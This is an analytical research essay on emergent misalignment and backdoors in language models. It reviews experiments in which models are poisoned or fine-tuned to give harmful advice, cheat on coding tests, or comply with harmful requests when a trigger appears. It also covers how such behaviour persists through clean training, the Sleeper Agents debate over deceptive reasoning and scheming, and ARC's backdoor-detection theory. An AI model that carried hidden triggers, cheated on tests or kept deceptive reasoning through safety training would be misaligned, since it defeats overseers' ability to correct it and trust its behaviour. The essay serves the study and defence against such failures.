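Nadaf's measurements suggest that the general solution is easy to learn because the pretrained model already contains most of it. Nadaf gave the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same text after a description of either a reckless or a careful speaker, and extracted a few directions from the differences in its activations. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut general misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4% without any fine-tuning. Removing the directions also eliminated the narrow bad advice, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes the misbehavior general.

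Nadaf also looked for a flat direction in parameter space that could explain why the model becomes misaligned so easily, but found none. The loss curved about seven times more sharply along the weight directions corresponding to misalignment than along random ones. A short step in a steep direction can change behavior a lot, which fits the small norm of the general solution. The result also means that a solution can be easy to reach without lying in a flat part of the loss landscape around the pretrained model.

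### Examples that mark the boundary

The medical dataset contains no good advice on other subjects, so it gives a model no evidence against the general rule. It may therefore be wrong to describe the prior as resisting the narrow rule.

Kaczér and colleagues tested the effect of such evidence by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,400 examples of bad medical advice, with 5% benign examples added.

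| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| With random benign examples | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| With selected benign examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |
| With a KL penalty on the medical data | 1.6% | 35.8% |

The examples in the third row were chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than aligned models do. About 270 of them nearly eliminated the general misbehavior and left the narrow misbehavior intact. The KL penalty in the last row worked less well because it was applied to the medical data, so it opposed the very behavior being trained. All these figures come from single runs.

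If training sampled from the posterior, these results would limit how strongly the prior favors the general solution. A model that misbehaves on a fifth of general questions, and otherwise answers like the original, loses about −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, on each benign example. Over 270 examples, that is about 60 nats. The loss on the selected examples is larger, but even at several nats each, the prior would favor the general solution by no more than about a thousand nats.

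A penalty during training can also mostly confine misbehavior to the training prompt without weakening it there. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to cheat on coding tests under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It cheated 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% of the time under others. When they penalized changes in how the model behaved with no system prompt, it cheated 74% of the time under the training prompt and 11% under the others.

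The objection is therefore largely right about how hard narrow misbehavior is to learn, because a little information about the boundary is enough. But it doesn't explain why the model prefers general misbehavior. When the training data don't cover other subjects, the prior or the optimizer determines how the model behaves on them, and in these experiments the model misbehaved generally. Missing examples also don't explain why a model that has already learned the narrow solution would move away from it once the penalty is removed.

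Ordinary backdoors are easy to learn partly because their training data include this information, which the clean reviews provided in the film example. The medical dataset has no comparable examples, and the regression account of contrast suggests why adding clean ones can reverse the outcome.

A distinctive context can apparently confine a trained behavior even without contrasting data. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models under various system prompts, without such data, and measured how far each prompt shifted the original model's activations. The larger the shift, the more the trained behavior stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two original models. A rare trigger string probably does the same, whereas the model may represent questions about medicine and finance too similarly to separate them easily.

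Other studies support this. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separated the topic of a request from the task, such as giving advice or writing a summary. Misalignment spread more readily to other topics within the same task than to other tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), misbehavior declined as prompts became less similar to the training data, as measured by the original model's activations, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the resulting misalignment.

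The "general" solution is less general than its name implies. Li and colleagues found that medical and financial training shifted one model's activations in similar directions, but medical advice and insecure code did not. They also dispute that the model simply adopts an evil persona, because the misbehavior of models prompted to act evil did not consistently decline with distance from the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that some apparent effects of realignment came from differences in response length. Soligo and colleagues' explanation, which contrasts narrow and general solutions, is best supported where training on bad advice in one area leads to bad advice in others.

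### Misbehavior that stays tied to cues

A model fine-tuned on a mix of harmful and benign examples can still misbehave in contexts the developer did not intend. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the same questions came with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%, even with only 20% insecure code in the training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

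The trigger was accidental. The conversations and the coding tasks differed in format, so a model could fit both by misbehaving only when a prompt looked like a coding task. The instruction contained enough of that format to bring the misbehavior back, even on questions unrelated to code. The benign data had limited when the model misbehaved but not the range of its misbehavior, as in Betley and colleagues' variant with a deliberate trigger.

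The same thing happened when the two kinds of data had the same format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. None of the recipes mentioned fishing trips, so the trigger had generalized from fish dishes to a related subject.

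Conditional misalignment also changes how we should interpret one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for legitimate purposes behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions had a classroom framing similar to that of the training data. The models had learned to misbehave despite the stated purpose, which only kept the misbehavior from appearing on the usual tests. Dubiński and colleagues raise the same concern about models trained on Kaczér and colleagues' mixtures, which might misbehave in response to medical cues despite low rates of misalignment on general questions.

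The amount of misbehavior that remains varies between models and datasets. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to give obviously false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that 3 of 721 answers were misaligned when the prompt contained harmless cues, similar to the low rate in the original.

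## Whether a backdoor fades when training stops rewarding it

Training on benign data taught the conditionally misaligned models when to behave well, but they often still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the harmful examples. Ordinary backdoors allow a simpler test of whether a learned behavior survives further training. Researchers train a model on poisoned examples, then continue with clean data alone. The result is hard to interpret as a measure of how strongly the prior resists a backdoor. Switching to clean data removes the evidence that worked against the prior, but gradient descent also leaves a behavior alone when no training example depends on it.

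### Drift and inertia

Clean data contain no triggered inputs, so training on them neither rewards nor punishes what the network does when the trigger appears. Whether the backdoor should then fade depends on whether the learner still counts the poisoned examples as evidence. An exact Bayesian learner does, and clean examples don't change the backdoor's odds if the network predicts them equally well with or without it. The backdoor therefore remains however long the clean training lasts.

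A sampler that dropped the poisoned examples from its data would lose the likelihood gain and keep only the prior cost $C$:

$$\log\frac{P(B \mid \text{clean data})}{P(N \mid \text{clean data})} = -C$$

If the prior disfavored the backdoor by 50 nats, this learner would keep it about once in $5 \times 10^{21}$ draws. If the prior disfavored it by only 0.2 nats, as with the strongest trigger in the linear classifier, the learner would keep it nearly half the time. Persistence in such a learner would therefore be a good measure of the prior.

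Continued training on clean data also leaves out the poisoned examples, but it starts from the backdoored parameters instead of drawing a fresh sample. It changes those parameters only in directions where the loss has a nonzero gradient. In the linear classifier, clean inputs give the trigger's weight no gradient, so plain gradient descent leaves it unchanged, however improbable its value is under the prior.

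Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pulls the trigger's weight toward zero, but often very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step removes a millionth of the weight, so halving it takes about 700,000 steps. That time depends on the two settings, not on how probable the backdoor is under the network's prior.

Fading is also ambiguous evidence of a pull toward the prior, because it may instead result from interference between tasks. In a deep network, the trigger detector shares parameters with the rest of the model, so clean training can damage it as a side effect.

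### Backdoors under further clean training

Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on poisoned examples until a trigger made it switch to German almost every time, then trained it on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The attack success rate declined slowly, at a pace that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier batches. With one mixture, the rate fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. The team compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind of mixing makes a backdoor last.

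All three models behaved nearly the same on the tests when this stage began. If the decay depended only on the function a network computes, the three backdoors should have weakened at about the same rate. They weakened at different rates, presumably because training on the three mixtures had left the models with different parameters. This is a reason not to treat the rate of decay as a measurement of the prior.

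In another run, the team trained an almost finished Pythia model on five fully poisoned batches, then completed its pretraining on clean text, which took just under 1,000 steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. On such a curve, the rate falls about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. We would expect this pattern if the detector lay partly in steep directions of the clean loss and partly in flat ones, because clean training would change the steep parts quickly and the flat parts very little. But the attack success rate reflects changes in the weights only indirectly, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

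A backdoor from fine-tuning disappeared more completely. Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless instructions, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the later instructions contained no such requests, so they did not contradict it.

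This could be a return to the prior, since the original Llama model refuses harmful requests. But training on harmless instructions doesn't obviously pull the weights back toward their original values, and accidental damage to the detector would produce the same behavior. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether the weights moved back toward those values or in some other direction.

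Clean data can also train a model directly against the backdoor behavior. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned to switch into German from 90 or 180 poisoned examples and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, so undoing most of the backdoor took roughly as many examples as creating it. Similar training reduced the rate in a poisoned Pythia model almost to zero.

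The team also cites earlier work in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant, while backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Assistant training usually includes refusals of harmful requests but very little related to gibberish. How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend a good deal on how closely the new training data relate to its behavior, even when the trigger never appears in them.

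### Model size

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained backdoors into Anthropic's Claude models, then gave them standard safety training. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in those trained with hidden reasoning. If larger models generally retain backdoors better, it may be because their prior favors simpler behavior less strongly, or because they have more room to store a backdoor where later training doesn't disturb it.

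Hu and colleagues also found that larger models showed the planted behavior more often after clean training. They pretrained models of three sizes on the same amount of text, with the same share of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to train each one as an agent. After this training, the model with 600 million parameters showed the planted behavior at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of triggered prompts. The rate was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion. With a second kind of trigger, the rates were much lower but also rose with model size, from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%.

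Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, but their results don't rule out that larger models learned it better in the first place. After pretraining, it is unclear how strong each backdoor was, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format of the test and their measured rates were therefore low. Once the 4-billion-parameter model had learned the format, there was little fading to explain, since its rate went from 92.0% after the first stage of clean training to 92.7% after the last.

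Other studies found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping less of the poisoned behavior. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), an ordinary backdoor showed up to 91% persistence in a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, but 4% in one with 1.5 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how much of a poisoned preference for one named entity over another remained after instruction tuning. A 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift that poisoning had caused, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

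That preference had no trigger, which may explain part of the disagreement. It can appear in any ordinary answer about the two entities, so instruction tuning can act on it directly. Most training examples don't elicit a behavior that depends on a rare trigger, so a larger model's ability to learn more from clean data wouldn't help remove it.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, is the closest check on the 2024 result. The researchers tried to remove each backdoor by training on helpful and harmless answers, or on answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful for other tasks. In the table, "reasoned answers" means that the normal answers used to create the backdoored model came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted.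 SOAP is an optimizer, like Adam.

| Model | Training that created the backdoor | After helpful answers | After pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Reasoned answers, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Ordinary answers, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion | Reasoned answers, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion | Reasoned answers, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
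| 8 billion | Ordinary answers, Adam | Still present | Still present |

In the replication, the most durable backdoor was in a small model. Reasoned answers made backdoors less durable, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite. The replication describes its evidence on size as weak, since other small models with similar backdoors lost them easily. Hubinger and colleagues had compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers, and not for training on example answers, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other.

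Backdoors that seemed to be gone sometimes came back. This happened when the researchers taught the pirate-style models to write normally again. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in clean training and then returned as the same training continued. A sampler that had gone back to the prior would almost never find the same arbitrary behavior again without poisoned examples, unless the prior gave that behavior a high probability. The parameters for the backdoor had most likely survived, and clean training had only kept them from affecting the output.

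Lowering the learning rate slowed the backdoor's removal more than expected from a constant pull toward simpler parameters. With pirate-style training, a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, while a rate of 0.0001 took more than ten times as long. At a third of the learning rate, a constant pull should take about three times as long. Random wandering through flat directions should take about nine times as long, because the squared distance grows with the square of the step size. The comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that removal times measure prior volume.

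### The dispute over Sleeper Agents

The *Sleeper Agents* result soon became part of an argument about scheming, the possibility that an AI system will behave well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines one reason to expect scheming, known as the counting argument. According to this argument, many goals would give a system reason to scheme and few would make it sincerely well behaved, so training should produce a schemer more often.

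Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, rejected this reasoning. They argued that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks overfit badly, because far more functions match the training data and go wrong elsewhere than match it and generalize. Networks generalize anyway, so counting possibilities does not predict what training finds.

Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Sleeper Agents*, replied in the comments that this comparison counts the wrong things. Only one straight line fits a row of points, but an enormous number of programs compute that line, because one can pad a short program with code that does nothing. If each function is weighted by the number of programs that compute it, the simple function gets more weight. One of the post's two authors answered that there is no reason to expect arguments about abstract programs to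 apply to neural networks, and that arguments about parameters deserved more attention, although none of those worked either.

Both sides came close to the idea of prior volume, but neither had measured it for schemers, and a formal argument can't measure it. Hubinger acknowledged that theoretical reasoning about what networks tend to learn is treacherous, and appealed to experiment. Hubinger argued that the *Sleeper Agents* models had disproved, at least for large models, the hypothesis that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. Training had removed it in small models.

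A critic in the thread objected that the experiment showed only that models explicitly trained on a conditional behavior did not forget it when trained on other behavior. Deceptive reasoning that arises by itself, as a means to some other goal, might have a very different basis in the parameters and respond differently to training. The critic thought the result gave only a tiny amount of evidence about such reasoning, outweighed by the success of instruction tuning in generalizing to new requests.

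Hubinger conceded that "disproved" may have been too strong and that nobody had observed deception arising naturally, but still considered the result the strongest evidence available. The best argument on this side comes from the models that reasoned in writing before they answered. Their deceptive reasoning was active during safety training, when the models used it to reach the well-behaved answers that training rewarded. It did not go away, and in one form of safety training it became more deceptive.

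This partly answers the objection from inertia. A detector for a rare string produces no gradient on clean inputs, but written reasoning affects every answer, so training has many opportunities to change it. If the prior strongly favored reaching the same answers without the deceptive reasoning, we might have expected that reasoning to shrink. However, it already led to answers that training rewarded, so the loss put little pressure on the model to remove it. Its survival suggests that any pull toward simpler reasoning was weak near those parameters and over that length of training.

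The critic replied by imagining the experiment reversed. Suppose researchers trained a model to reason kindly when a trigger was present, then trained it to be mean otherwise, and found that the trigger still produced kind reasoning. Few people would conclude that training can't remove kindness in general. This is a good objection to drawing a broad conclusion from the backdoor alone, but a weaker one to drawing it from the written reasoning, which was active during safety training.

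The experiment shows that a large model can keep deceptive reasoning once it has it, but provides less evidence about how such reasoning arises. The later replication makes even the first finding less general, because whether a similar backdoor survived depended on the optimizer, the learning rate and the training answers.

### Behavior that no training example rewards

Poisoned examples give a backdoor a likelihood gain, but a schemer has none. It behaves in training just as a sincerely well-behaved model does, so the two fit the data equally well, and under posterior sampling only the prior is left:

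$$\log\frac{P(\text{schemer} \mid D)}{P(\text{sincere} \mid D)} = \log\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{sincere})}$$

An experiment in which the poisoned examples supply thousands of nats can't show even the sign of this quantity. It could be negative, because scheming requires extra reasoning about when to defect, or positive, if scheming is a small addition to the general capacity for pursuing goals that training rewards. A backdoor triggered by a random string has no comparable connection to anything useful.

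Carlsmith roughly estimates that a scheming goal could save a model at most about 50 parameters by being especially easy to point to. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals, an efficient code needs about 50 bits on average to point to one of them, and he assumes one parameter per bit. He considers this saving very small compared with a trillion parameters. But if those 50 bits were a difference in log prior probability and training sampled from the posterior, they would favor the schemer by a factor of about $10^{15}$. The saving could instead be irrelevant if gradient descent simply builds on whatever goals the model acquires first.

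Emergent misalignment shows that a model can develop behavior that no training example rewarded, although the training did reward closely related behavior. It is better evidence than a backdoor of how unrewarded behavior can appear, but it does not show a model behaving badly after training that rewarded only good behavior.

### Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, uses backdoors to study how one might detect a deceptively aligned model, and makes no claim about how likely such a model is. A deceptively aligned model reasons about its training objective and performs well on it unless there are signs that it has left training. The sincerely aligned model corresponds to the original model, the deceptive one to the backdoored model, and the signs that training is over to the trigger. In both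 cases, two models agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and differ on a few that matter.

Deceptive alignment, however, would come from ordinary training rather than from someone planting it, so the training process is the adversary in this analogy. ARC acknowledges that an adversary without constraints always wins, and that any particular constraint may not describe training realistically.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, presents the theory as a game. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ from some class. An input $x^*$ is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the same class that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which, with full access to the function.

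The random choice of trigger is essential. Take the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the function that outputs 1 on the trigger and move the 1 to a random input. The altered function would look exactly like an unaltered one. Inspecting a function alone therefore can't reveal whether it is backdoored, just as Khaddaj and colleagues found that nothing in a dataset separates a trigger from an ordinary feature.

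With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of error is at most a constant multiple of ε times the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. Many times over, the defender trains a new model on a sample of the suspect function's outputs, small enough that it probably includes none of the altered inputs. The defender then takes a majority vote of these models to estimate the original function's output on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the proof's constants give samples of about 200,000 inputs and an error of about 1.5%.

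ARC argues that if a deceptive model and an aligned one differed on a larger share of inputs than the reciprocal of the VC dimension, they would often disagree during ordinary training, and training would remove the deceptive behavior. The dangerous cases are therefore those where the two models differ more rarely, and the theorem makes detecting these possible in principle.

ARC doubts that the defense would transfer to a schemer, though. A schemer's trigger depends on the system's own careful reasoning about its situation, so it is not random. Training a new model from scratch could reproduce the deception, since the process that created it would be the same. Many regularizers (methods that favor simpler or more typical solutions) might also favor deceptive alignment, because strategic reasoning toward a goal can be deeper and more general than the alternatives. The defense replaces a "strange"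 function with a more "normal" one, so it would fail if the deceptive function were already the normal one.

With limited computing power, if a fast method can learn every function in a class from examples, then a fast method can also detect backdoors in that class. The converse is false, and one counterexample is a class of random functions that no fast method can learn. Each function's description openly states any exception it has, so a defender can simply look for one. In general circuits, by contrast, an attacker can hide a single altered input so well that no fast method detects it noticeably better than chance, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

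Kaneko's lemma is about learning the trigger rule and these results are about learning the original function, but neither depends on a prior over functions. The VC dimension depends on which functions a class contains, not on how much parameter space each one occupies, so changing the spread of a network's initial weights can change the prior enormously without changing the VC dimension. The theorem therefore can't show that backdoors are improbable before training, or that gradient descent would avoid them if they were.

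In one variant of the defense, the defender draws random functions near the suspect one instead of training new models. The probability of drawing a function falls exponentially with the number of inputs on which it differs from the suspect one. This works almost as well, because the drawn functions usually lack the alteration at a random trigger. The variant more closely resembles the sampler that no longer uses the poisoned examples, except that it weights functions by their distance from the suspect function rather than by their prior volume.

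A similar experiment on real networks could help distinguish inertia from a weak prior. Researchers could continue training on clean data, adding noise and a pull toward the initialization distribution so that a long run approximately samples from the posterior without the poison. Some runs would start from backdoored networks and others from clean ones. If the backdoor's frequency still differed between the two groups, the sampling would not yet have overcome inertia. Once the frequencies matched, they would provide an estimate of the backdoor's prior odds, as long as those odds were not too small to measure.
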